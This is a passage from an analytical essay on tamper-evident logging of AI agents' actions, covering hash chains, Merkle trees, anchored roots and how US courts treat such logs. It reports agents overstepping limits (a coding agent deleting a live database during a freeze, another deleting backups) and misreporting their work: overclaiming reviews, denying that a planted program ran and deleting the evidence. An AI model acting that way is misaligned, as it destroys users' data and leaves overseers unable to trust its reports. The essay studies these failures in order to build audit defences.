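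There is stronger evidence that good logging adds little delay. Nian and colleagues placed a checkpoint between the model and its tools to examine each call before it ran and write a signed log entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the checkpoint added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than about 23 milliseconds to 99% of them. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so a user would not notice. The checkpoint recorded each tool call in full, but it identified only the calling agent and its session, not the whole chain of delegation behind the call.

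Shaw's stricter system is slower because it saves each entry to disk before the agent may proceed. One customer could make about 58 decisions a second before responses became slow. That limit could constrain a company running thousands of agents, but not Ana's. Shaw took all these measurements on one laptop.

The third piece of evidence concerns text whose logs are missing. Nian and colleagues had groups of four to six agents write text with a hidden statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. From the text alone, they could attribute 82% to 87% of the tokens (the units in which models write, roughly words) to the right agent. After they removed all names and identifiers, the figure for identifying agents fell to 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The technique works only if whoever runs the model planted the signal in advance. Even then it would not help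 Ben much, because he already knows that Ana's agent wrote the sentence, and no signal in the wording can recover her instructions.

### Why an agent's own account is not a log

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes an agent's plan and report, which are text the model wrote, from its log, which is the sequence of tool calls it carried out. Asking the agent what it did would be much easier than using a log, but the agent's report can be false even when the log is accurate.

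In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. By his account, the agent deleted his live database during a freeze on changes, then told him that restoring the earlier version would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data anyway, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes him as saying that the restoration did work. If he had relied on the agent's account, he would have given up on data he could still recover.

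Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and promised an investigation, according to NDTV, but the public account comes largely from Lemkin's posts. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a restoration also reverses the "AI conversation context", so repairing the damage could have removed part of the evidence of how it happened.

A log should therefore be stored where neither the agent nor a repair can reach it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a similar accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder says an agent deleted its live database and the backups stored with it in a single request to the cloud provider. A log on the same storage would probably have been deleted too.

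Controlled studies provide better evidence that agents misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models tasks such as a security review of a billing service, and compared their final reports with transcripts of what they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file it had to review completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Nobody had told the agents to cheat, and the prompts asked them to explain what they had covered.

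Agents also misreport events that they had reason to think were dangerous. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), researchers planted a program under the name of a software module that agents might load. The program ran in 62 trials, but agents mentioned the problem in their final reports in only 13 of them, and in some of those reports they denied that the program had run. In one trial the agent deleted the file that proved it had run, but a separate log of the file system still showed what had happened.

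The same problem occurs in real work, not only in tests. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also built an automatic checker that compares a report with the session record, and it agreed closely with their own judgements. This is encouraging for the substitution claim, since a proper record makes false reports fairly easy to catch. Most of the evidence comes from coding, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a two-week trial of agents with email accounts and other tools, also found agents reporting unfinished tasks as complete.

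It is harder to decide whether the log must include the model's written reasoning, and there are sensible reasons to leave it out. Many models write out their thinking before they act, which could help explain why Ana's agent made the claim. But this too is text that the model wrote, and Smyth and colleagues cite research showing that such reasoning can omit what actually drove an answer. It is also long and may repeat private information, and some providers give customers only a summary of it.

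Leaving out the model's reasoning would still lose some evidence. Suppose the reasoning read, "Ana mentioned a repair, but buyers will be put off, so I'll leave it out." That would suggest the model omitted the repair deliberately rather than because it misread her message, which would help anyone bringing a claim against its maker. It would matter less to Ben's claim against Ana, which depends mainly on what she told the agent and what she knew. If only the reasoning or her instructions can be kept, it is better to keep her instructions.

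### Attempts at a common format

A shared format would help an investigator combine records from Ana, a model provider and a website, but no such format has yet become an established standard for agents.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a design for an audit trail and a working open-source library. The trail covers a model from training to deployment and records who approved each change. It could show which version was in use on the day of the sale and who had released it. Nian and colleagues point out that it does not cover the events of an agent's run, such as tool calls and retries.

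The main international effort is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which sets out requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems generally. Zhao reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by late August 2026. The entry for the European version, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gave a publication date of June 2027.

A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is drafting a system for managing agents' identities that sets seven minimum fields for audit records. Zhao notes that these include the action an agent requested but not that action's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A log with only those fields would have the gap that Nian and colleagues warn about.

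*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is the more detailed draft. It is an individual proposal that no IETF working group has adopted, and the August 2026 version expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it. It describes ISO/IEC 24970 as covering the life cycle of AI systems, when that standard is about logging, so its descriptions of other standards need checking.

Sharif's draft addresses several of the problems above. It marks whether an entry dates from before or after the action, and in more trusted settings it calls for a recorder separate from the agent. Shaw reports that the latest revision adds signed statements of completeness. But none of the twelve mandatory fields in the August version identifies the user, and recording the model's identity is optional.

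To protect privacy, the draft also bars raw inputs and outputs from the log. The log stores hashes instead, which are short codes computed from the text that cannot be used to reproduce it. If Ana handed over her original instruction, its hash could confirm that it was genuine, but if she had deleted it, the log could meet every requirement of the draft and still not show what she had told her agent. The draft allows operators to keep the full text in a separate system but does not require them to.

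## How a log can show that it was changed

Suppose Ana's log does contain her instruction, which reads, "It was in an accident in 2023, but don't mention that." Once Ben complains, she has an obvious reason to delete or reword it. According to premise 3, anyone who checked the log afterwards would see that she had. Cryptographers have worked on making such changes detectable since the early 1990s. Their methods are reliable and take little computing, provided that some trace of the log leaves Ana's control before she has a reason to change it.

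### Linking the entries

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The code serves as a fingerprint of the text because the same text always gives the same code, moving one comma gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one.

A hash chain uses these codes to tie each entry to all the entries before it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of agents' runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. If H is the hash function, eᵢ is the i-th entry, and ‖ means joining two texts end to end, each link in the chain is

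hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where h₀ is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Say the log has four entries: Ana's instruction (e₁), the advertisement (e₂), Ben's question about accidents (e₃) and the agent's false answer (e₄). If Ana rewords e₁, h₁ changes. Since h₁ is part of the input to h₂, h₂ changes too, and so do h₃ and h₄. Anyone who kept the original h₄ can recompute the chain from the entries Ana hands over and see that the result doesn't match. Deleting e₂, or swapping e₂ and e₃, would have the same effect.

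Anyone can compute the hashes, so Ana could reword e₁, recompute all four links in a fraction of a second, and hand over a chain with no errors. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity check for AI agents that design genomes, states that its own log has this weakness as long as one party controls both the log and the software that verifies it. Removing entries from the end is even easier, because the entries before them still form a valid chain. If Ana drops e₄, the other three entries look like a complete log.

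A hash chain that only the operator holds can reveal accidental changes and changes made by people with limited access, but the operator can still change the log undetected. Preventing that requires either a secret that she no longer has or a hash that someone else holds.

### Keys that the machine erases

A message authentication code is a tag that a computer calculates from a text and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce a valid tag for a changed entry. But the logging machine needs the key to calculate tags, so an intruder who takes over the machine also gets the key.

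*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) proposes changing the key used to tag log entries after every entry. The machine hashes the current key to get the next one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases each key once it has been used. Nobody can reverse the hash, so an intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't work out the earlier ones. The intruder can delete old entries but can't forge replacements. A trusted machine elsewhere knows the first key, A₀, so it can derive all the others and check every tag. Each finished log also ends with a closing entry, so an intruder who cut off the end would have to forge a new closing entry with a key the machine has already erased.

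Cryptographers call this property forward integrity, a term Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee introduced in 1997. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) gives constructions of this kind with security proofs.

The method suits machines that are often offline, such as the electronic wallets that Schneier and Kelsey use as an example. They note that a machine with a constant, reliable connection doesn't need the method, because it can send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. Ana's agent is close to being such a machine, since it has to be online to write to Ben.

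Erasing keys would also fail to stop Ana from forging entries. The method assumes that the machine worked as intended until someone broke into it, but Ana controls her laptop from the start. She could copy A₀ before the first entry and use it to forge whatever she liked later. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey wrote that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

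### Trees and short proofs

Hash chains are also awkward to check. To prove that e₁ belongs to a chain, Ana would have to supply every later entry as well, including any that have nothing to do with Ben. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs. With four entries, the calculation has three stages:

- Hash each entry: a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃), d = H(e₄).
- Hash the results in pairs: p = H(a ‖ b), q = H(c ‖ d).
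- Hash those two together to get the root: r = H(p ‖ q).

The root is a fingerprint of the whole log. Suppose Ben's lawyer obtained r from an independent source. The operator can prove that e₁ was in the log by handing over e₁, b and q. The lawyer hashes e₁ to get a, joins a and b to get p, and joins p and q to get the root. If the result equals r, e₁ was in the log with exactly that wording. The lawyer sees the hashes b and q but none of the other entries.

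Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of a million events takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted the Merkle tree for logs that keep growing. Its history tree can prove that an entry is in the log, as above, and that a newer version of the log still contains every entry from an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log had four entries when its root was r, and now has seven. The original four form the left half of the new tree, so the operator only has to supply the hash of the right half. If hashing r together with that hash gives the new root, the original entries are intact. In a test log of 80 million events, the proof for a single entry took about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have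 needed 800 megabytes.

A history tree can also carry labels. If every entry about Ben is labelled with his name, the operator can hand over those entries with a proof that the log holds no others with that label. This makes it hard to withhold an inconvenient entry, as long as the software labelled the entries correctly when it made them. An operator can use the same technique to delete expired entries and prove that it deleted nothing else, which would be useful under a retention duty with a time limit.

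### Which changes would show

| Attack | Chain that only the operator holds | Chain with erased keys | Tree whose root someone else holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | Shows, unless the operator recomputes the later links | Shows, if the entry predates the break-in | Shows, if the entry predates the root |
| Delete an entry from the middle | As for an edit | As for an edit | As for an edit |
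| Reorder entries | As for an edit | As for an edit | As for an edit |
| Cut off the end | Does not show | Shows, because the closing entry is missing | Shows for entries that predate the latest root |
| Show different logs to different people | Does not show | Does not show | Shows only if those people compare roots |

An outside party could also hold the latest hash of a chain, which would serve much the same purpose as the root of a tree. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, lets operators read this hash and store it where they can't alter it. The tree has the advantage of short proofs that reveal less.

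In either case, a root can reveal changes only to entries made before it was lodged. If Ana lodges one every midnight and Ben complains at noon, she can still rewrite that morning's entries undetected, but not last week's, which probably include her instruction about the accident.

Two agents could also help verify each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines exchange their latest hashes when they communicate, and that each record the other's hash in its own log. If Ben had used an agent too, its log would hold a hash of Ana's log from each exchange. If Ana later changed an entry made before an exchange, her log would no longer match the hash in Ben's.

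### Certificate Transparency and its monitors

The web already relies on public logs of this kind. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate in which a certification authority vouches that the server belongs to the bank's web address. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong party, that party can pose as the bank. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies Certificate Transparency, a system for exposing such certificates. Authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, and each log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Independent monitors keep fetching new entries, and the owners of web addresses can check these for certificates they never requested.

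Authorities have a strong reason to submit their certificates, because browsers can reject any that come without a receipt. This makes the logs much more complete. Something similar could work for agents if counterparties rejected every message that came without a receipt from a log. But Ben would have to know that he was dealing with an agent before he could ask for a receipt, so he would still need the AI disclosure that the log was meant to replace.

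The operator of a public log could still show different versions to different people. Each version would have its own root and pass every check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. One remedy is for users to compare the roots they receive. *NovaFabric* instead has a group of independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it, so an operator with two versions would have to get the witnesses to sign both roots.

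Someone also has to read the entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certification authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public internet service run by the security company Cloudflare. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) drew public attention to several of them that September. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone abused the certificates. But Cloudflare had missed them, although it had the skill and motive to check and, as the SANS Internet Storm Center pointed out, should have been able to find them itself in the public logs.

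Ana's log would be private and have no monitors. The lack of monitors matters less here than it would for certificates, because a complaint from Ben would prompt a check. That check only requires that her root was stored outside her control before she had a reason to change the log.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine chains, trees and outside fingerprints in a recorder for AI agents. It makes one entry for each action, with eight fields:

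- the tool call that the model proposed
- the safety rules that applied, and their verdicts
- any human approval
- what actually ran
- what it changed
- the sources and earlier results that the agent drew on
- the versions of the agent's code and tools
- any other agent that had delegated the task

There is no separate field for the user's instructions. Unless an operator added one, the recorder could protect every message to Ben without storing the sentence that Ana wants to delete.

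The recorder links its entries in a hash chain and groups them into epochs, typically of 100 events. At the end of epoch t, it builds a Merkle tree with root Mₜ and calculates an epoch root, Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), which ties the epoch to the one before it. It then anchors the epoch root by publishing it on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain so that no single party can rewrite it. Only the 32-byte root and a pointer to the previous one go onto the blockchain. The events stay with the operator, who can encrypt each one with a separate key.

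Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. The paper's abstract presents these figures as overhead, but its measurements show that they are totals. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the overhead is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Closing an epoch took longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to build the tree and sign the root, but a user would not notice either delay.

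Anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both figures are projections from 100 transactions on a test network, with assumed fees and exchange rates. If selling the car took 400 events, Ana would pay about one cent at the lower price.

Counting events is a poor way to set the length of an epoch for a slow agent. If Ana's agent took 20 actions a day, it would need five days to fill an epoch, and until then she could alter the entries without contradicting any published root. Closing the epoch every hour, full or not, would cut that window to an hour and cost less than six cents a day.

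To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The chain alone detected every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the final event because there was no later entry to conflict with them. Adding the tree made those changes detectable. Neither the chain nor the tree could detect a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log that share a beginning, but comparing the versions with the anchored roots exposed all ten forks. There were no false alarms.

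These rates apply to a careless attacker, since the chain could expose the edits only because the test left the later hashes unchanged. If an operator recomputed all the hashes, neither the chain nor the tree would expose the edits, and detection would depend entirely on the anchored roots. Detecting that someone has cut off the end of the log also requires a copy stored elsewhere.

The test logs came from a program that imitates an agent's activity. The only real data were five coding runs with 38 events in total, used to check the recorder's speed. That is too little to show how well such a log would help a real investigator. This matters less for the detection results, which follow from how hashes work, whatever the kind of event.

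A checker also needs to know which recorder is official. Otherwise Ana could run two, one with her real instructions and one with innocent ones, anchor both, and later produce only the innocent version. Bindschaedler and colleagues deal with this by having operators publish their recorder's identity and by counting only the earliest root it anchors for each epoch. A retention duty would have to require operators to register the recorder before the agent starts work.

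### Timestamping services and write-once storage

An operator can also record a root without a blockchain. A timestamping authority can sign a statement that it received a particular hash at a particular time, or a transparency log like those used for certificates can publish the root. The operator can also put the log itself on write-once storage, which prevents anyone from overwriting it and has long been used for financial records.

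Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain removes the need for the two sides to agree in advance on whom to trust. They accept that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a firm's internal checks, and that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have already agreed on one. They did not compare these options experimentally.

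The argument for blockchains is reasonable for two companies that share no regulator and trust none of the same institutions. It is weaker for the claim that logs can replace disclosure, because that claim assumes the law requires the log. The same law could list acceptable timestamping services, so Ana and Ben would not have to agree on one. A timestamp alone doesn't prevent an operator from keeping two histories, and a blockchain prevents this only if the operator has registered the recorder.

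Write-once storage protects Ben only if someone other than Ana controls it. She could not alter a write-once disc in her own desk drawer, but she could lose it or replace it with another. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), whose design also uses a blockchain, notes that if any operator runs her own append-only log, other people still have to trust her.

Lodging a fingerprint doesn't preserve the log. If Ana destroys her entries and nobody has a copy, the fingerprint proves that a log existed but not what was in it.

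### Logs on busy machines

Operating systems can log the files that programs open and the connections they make. These logs can help when an agent's own record fails, but they have to record far more events than a log of tool calls does.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Rui Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing logging systems lost between 31% and 98% of their entries under heavy load. Many systems also queue entries before protecting them, which gives an intruder a brief chance to alter them.

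Nitro runs inside the core of the Linux operating system and protects each log entry as soon as it arrives. Like Schneier and Kelsey's design, it replaces the key after every entry. Each processor core signs its own entries, so none has to wait for another. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better in more realistic ones, and it lost almost no data. An earlier system stored its old tags unencrypted, so an intruder could delete the latest entries and put back an old tag that matched the remaining ones. Nitro prevents this attack by encrypting the tags it stores.

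Slowness is therefore no longer a strong objection to tamper-evident logs, even on busy machines. But Nitro assumes that the machine can be trusted until an intruder takes over, so it would protect a company from a hacker better than it would protect Ben from Ana.

Few agents have any of these protections. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed made records tamper-evident or protected them cryptographically. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen software frameworks for running agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Premise 3 is realistic, because the techniques are mature and cost little. But to make it true, the law would have to require operators to keep logs and also to store a fingerprint of them elsewhere soon after the events.

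### False entries and missing entries

All these methods protect whatever the recorder wrote, whether or not it was true. In an experiment by Dai and colleagues that Zhao cites, a hash chain exposed none of 28 planted falsehoods because the software that operated the agent had falsified the record before sealing it. Similarly, if Ana's agent misread her and saved the note "Ana confirms that the car has a clean history", the chain would preserve that note just as it would preserve her real words.

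Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues also gave people and AI models 115 genuine records and a copy of each with one alteration. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the genuine records. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the genuine records. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the genuine records.

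An event that never reaches the recorder leaves no trace. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder would reveal that a whole epoch was missing, but not that an action within an epoch had bypassed the recorder. They suggest that special hardware could one day prove that the agent's actions were passing through an unmodified recorder, but they have not built this. Lodging a fingerprint doesn't help, because an omitted action changes neither the signed entries nor the fingerprint, as Zhao proves.

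Such gaps occur without dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, the record was missing tool calls for this or a similar reason but still looked complete.

Dai and colleagues found these gaps by keeping a second record outside the agent's software. It covered the agent's traffic with the model, the programs the agent started and the files it changed. For one set of runs, they fixed the rules for comparing the two records in advance. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks were all short coding jobs, but the principle should also apply to an agent that sells cars.

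The second record has to cover the agent's actions as well as its conversation with the model. In a further experiment, the software changed a failed program test to a pass before the result reached the model or the record of the model's traffic, so that record contained the false result too. The researchers caught the change in all 11 cases because they had separately logged whether each test program reported success or failure when it finished.

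The company that hosts the model could provide an independent check on the log. Dai and colleagues retrieved the host's stored copies of 708 calls to the model, and every copy matched their own record exactly. Comparing a log with such copies could reveal a reworded instruction even if Ana had never deposited a root anywhere, though it would not show who typed the instruction.

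## Chain of custody and what courts accept

Suppose Ben obtains Ana's log, and its hashes match a root that she lodged before the sale. Under Premise 4, a court or regulator could rely on such a log. A court would still have to decide whether to admit it as evidence, and then how far to believe it. The log would usually be easy to admit. Whether a court should believe it depends much more on who kept it and whether the other side could examine how it was made.

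### From sealed bags to hashed files

Chain of custody matters most for things that look alike. One bag of white powder resembles another, so a police officer who seizes a bag seals and numbers it, and everyone who handles it afterwards signs for it. If the laboratory receives a bag with the same number and an unbroken seal, the court can be fairly sure that the chemist tested what the officer seized.

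Digital files are easier to copy perfectly and easier to change by accident. An examiner can work on an exact copy and leave the original alone, but merely switching on a laptop can alter files and timestamps. Two widely used guides adapt the old practice to these conditions. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, covers the first handling of digital evidence. NIST SP 800-86, a 2006 guide from the US standards agency, continues through examination, analysis and reporting. Applied to Ana's log, the early steps would be:

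- Identification: the examiner works out where relevant records might be, such as Ana's laptop, the model provider's servers, the advertising website and Ben's phone.
- Collection: the examiner takes the laptop itself, or copies its data without altering them.
- Hashing: the examiner computes a hash of the original and of the copy, and checks that they match.
- Transfer records: everyone who handles the evidence notes when, why and what they did, including any change they could not avoid.
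- Storage: the original stays in a secure place, and experts work only on copies.

A chain-of-custody record begins when someone collects the evidence. If an examiner hashes Ana's log a week after Ben complains, the hash can show that nobody has changed the file since then, but not whether Ana changed it during that week. A root lodged before the sale covers the earlier period. In a small dispute, there may be no examiner. Ana would export the log herself and email it to Ben, so the first person in the chain of custody would be the one he is accusing.

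US courts usually admit evidence despite a gap in the chain of custody and leave the jury to decide how much the gap matters. Even a neutral custodian can mishandle evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions that the courts service of England and Wales covered up a fault in its software that had caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or apparently missing.

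### Authenticity, reliability and weight

A log is authentic if it is what the person offering it claims it is, for example, the file that Ana's recorder wrote during the sale. It is reliable if the process that produced it gives correct results. Its weight is how far it persuades the judge or jury on the point in dispute.

An authentic log can still be unreliable, or carry little weight on the question in dispute. If the recorder's clock ran an hour slow, the log would be authentic but its times would be wrong. An accurate entry showing that Ana approved a message would be authentic and reliable, but would carry little weight on whether she had read it. A matching hash is strong evidence that the log is authentic, but it is not evidence that the clock was right or that Ana read the message.

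### Getting Ana's log admitted

The Federal Rules of Evidence apply in US federal courts. Ben's $3,000 claim would go to a state court, quite possibly a small-claims court where the judge applies evidence rules loosely. But most states have modelled their rules on the federal ones, and the federal rules would apply directly to many larger disputes between companies.

To authenticate an item under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. Ben could easily meet this standard if Ana handed over the log during the lawsuit, because when a party produces a document from its own files, courts commonly treat it as genuine if the opponent uses it against that party.

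Ana would need to do more if she offered the log in her own defence. She could use any of three provisions:

- Rule 901(b)(9) lets her describe the recorder and show that it "produces an accurate result".
- Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing, so that no witness has to come to court to authenticate the log.
- Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify that a copy matches the original, normally by comparing hashes.

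Under the last two, Ana must notify Ben in advance and let him inspect the record and the certificate. A certificate under Rule 902(14) shows only that the copy is accurate, so it would still be true if Ana had rewritten the log the day before it was copied.

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines how courts use that rule. It found only nineteen federal opinions on the question between January 2020 and April 2026, nearly all about data from devices such as phones, computers and GPS units. The evidence was admissible, or potentially so, in twelve. The party offering the evidence had relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two. Thirteen opinions mentioned the simpler alternative, a witness who knows what the item is.

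Some of the courts required more than evidence that the item was genuine. A federal court in Mississippi would not accept data on a UPS truck's movements on certificates alone, because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that produced the data. A court in New York declined to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages before trial because the government's certificate did not establish their origins or reliability. The essay criticises these courts for confusing authenticity with reliability, which raises a threshold that is meant to be low. But the stricter requirement helps anyone facing an agent's log, because the operator has to explain how the recorder works as well as swear that the file came from it.

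According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, a certificate under Rule 902(13) establishes that computer output is authentic, but the other side can still argue that the output is wrong.

### Hearsay, and the agent's own statements

Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The federal definition covers only statements by people, so a record that a machine makes automatically is usually not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a pin that Google Earth placed on a map from a set of coordinates was not hearsay, because the program, not a person, put it there. The court treated the risk of machine error as a matter of authentication.

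Ana's log contains text written by people and text generated by software, so the answer depends on the entry and what it is meant to prove.

| Entry | What it would be used to prove | Is it hearsay? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's instruction, "don't mention that" | Ana meant to hide the accident | No, because Ben is using Ana's own words against her |
| The agent's message that the car "has never been in an accident" | The agent made the claim | No, because Ben is not offering it as true |
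| The automatic record of when the message went out | When Ben received the claim | No, because no person made the statement |
| The agent's note, "Ana told me about the accident and wants buyers to know" | What Ana told the agent | Not under the present definition, because no person wrote it |

The last row is the troubling one. Suppose the log lacks Ana's original instruction, and she offers the note as evidence that the software was at fault. If a human assistant had written the note, Ben could object that it was hearsay and insist on questioning the assistant. He cannot make that objection to a note written by software, even though agents often misreport what they have done.

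Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has proposed closing this gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. In his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Under his proposal, courts would use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit. The Advisory Committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

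The committee's objection is weaker than it looks, because hearsay law also excludes statements by people who can no longer be questioned. But Bellin's change would create a new problem for logs, because courts would have to separate what the model wrote, such as the note, from what the recorder captured, such as the time of a tool call. They would also have to decide whether an AI agent's statement counts against its user, as an employee's statement about their work counts against an employer. If it did not, Ben might lose some of his best evidence.

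The business-records exception, Rule 803(6), admits some records that would otherwise be excluded as hearsay. The record must have been made at or near the time of the event, by someone with knowledge of it or from information that person supplied. A business must have kept it in the course of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. The court can still exclude it if the opponent shows that the source or the method of preparation is untrustworthy. A car dealer whose staff approve an agent's messages could probably use the exception for their notes, but Ana probably could not, because she is selling only one car.

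The business records exception rests on the idea that a business needs accurate records to run itself. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as a business record because such reports were mainly for use in litigation, not for running trains. An operator's log has a stronger claim to the exception, since software creates it before any dispute and engineers use it to fix faults. If an operator kept a log only because the law required it and never looked at it, the log would lack some of the routine checking that makes business records trustworthy.

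### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party might avoid this scrutiny by offering an AI system's conclusion directly, or through a technician who ran the system but cannot explain the result. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to the conclusion even if no expert presents it.

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026, after comments closed, the committee redrafted the rule but did not advance it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated evidence", requires advance notice, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases, other proof could suffice,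 such as validation tests showing a low error rate.

Critics argue that the rule is unnecessary or too broad. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers it redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. A witness whose testimony appears in a U.S. Courts hearing packet (2026) searched for but found no cases in which someone had offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that the word "machine" in the first draft would cover an ordinary computer printout, but the redraft largely addresses this objection.

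Supporters reply that the gap is real. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that courts are already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some opponents feared that the rule would invite more such evidence, but Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that the status quo already allows it, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. The two sides' evidence conflicts less than it seems, because few evidentiary rulings produce a written opinion, and tools such as facial recognition are not generative AI.

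The rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, and it may never do so. The committee took up the subject again in October 2026, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Rule 707 would have little effect on most of Ana's log, because a list of messages and tool calls is not something an expert would give an opinion on. The rule would matter if a company had an AI system read a million log entries and offered the system's conclusion that the agent had acted properly. The draft's explanatory note would then direct the judge to ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

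A second draft, Rule 901(c), deals with evidence fabricated with generative AI. It could apply if Ben suspected that Ana had used a model to write a plausible log after he complained. He would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. Ana would then have to persuade the judge that the log was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists facts that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested could support such a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the chain of custody, and the offering party's known use of generative AI. Anyone offering an agent's log is already known to use generative AI, so that fact alone should count for little. A root lodged early would be a good answer to the whole challenge.

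The committee has not adopted this draft either, because few courts have faced the problem. Fifteen of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026 reported that someone had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. Brinsa points out that the survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned.

### The Post Office and its Horizon records

The best test of trusting an operator's own records is Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and the British Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to cover many of the shortfalls Horizon showed, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft and false accounting. There were over 900 wrongful prosecutions, according to Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight*, and the Post Office brought about 700 of them itself. In those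 cases it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it controlled access to the records.

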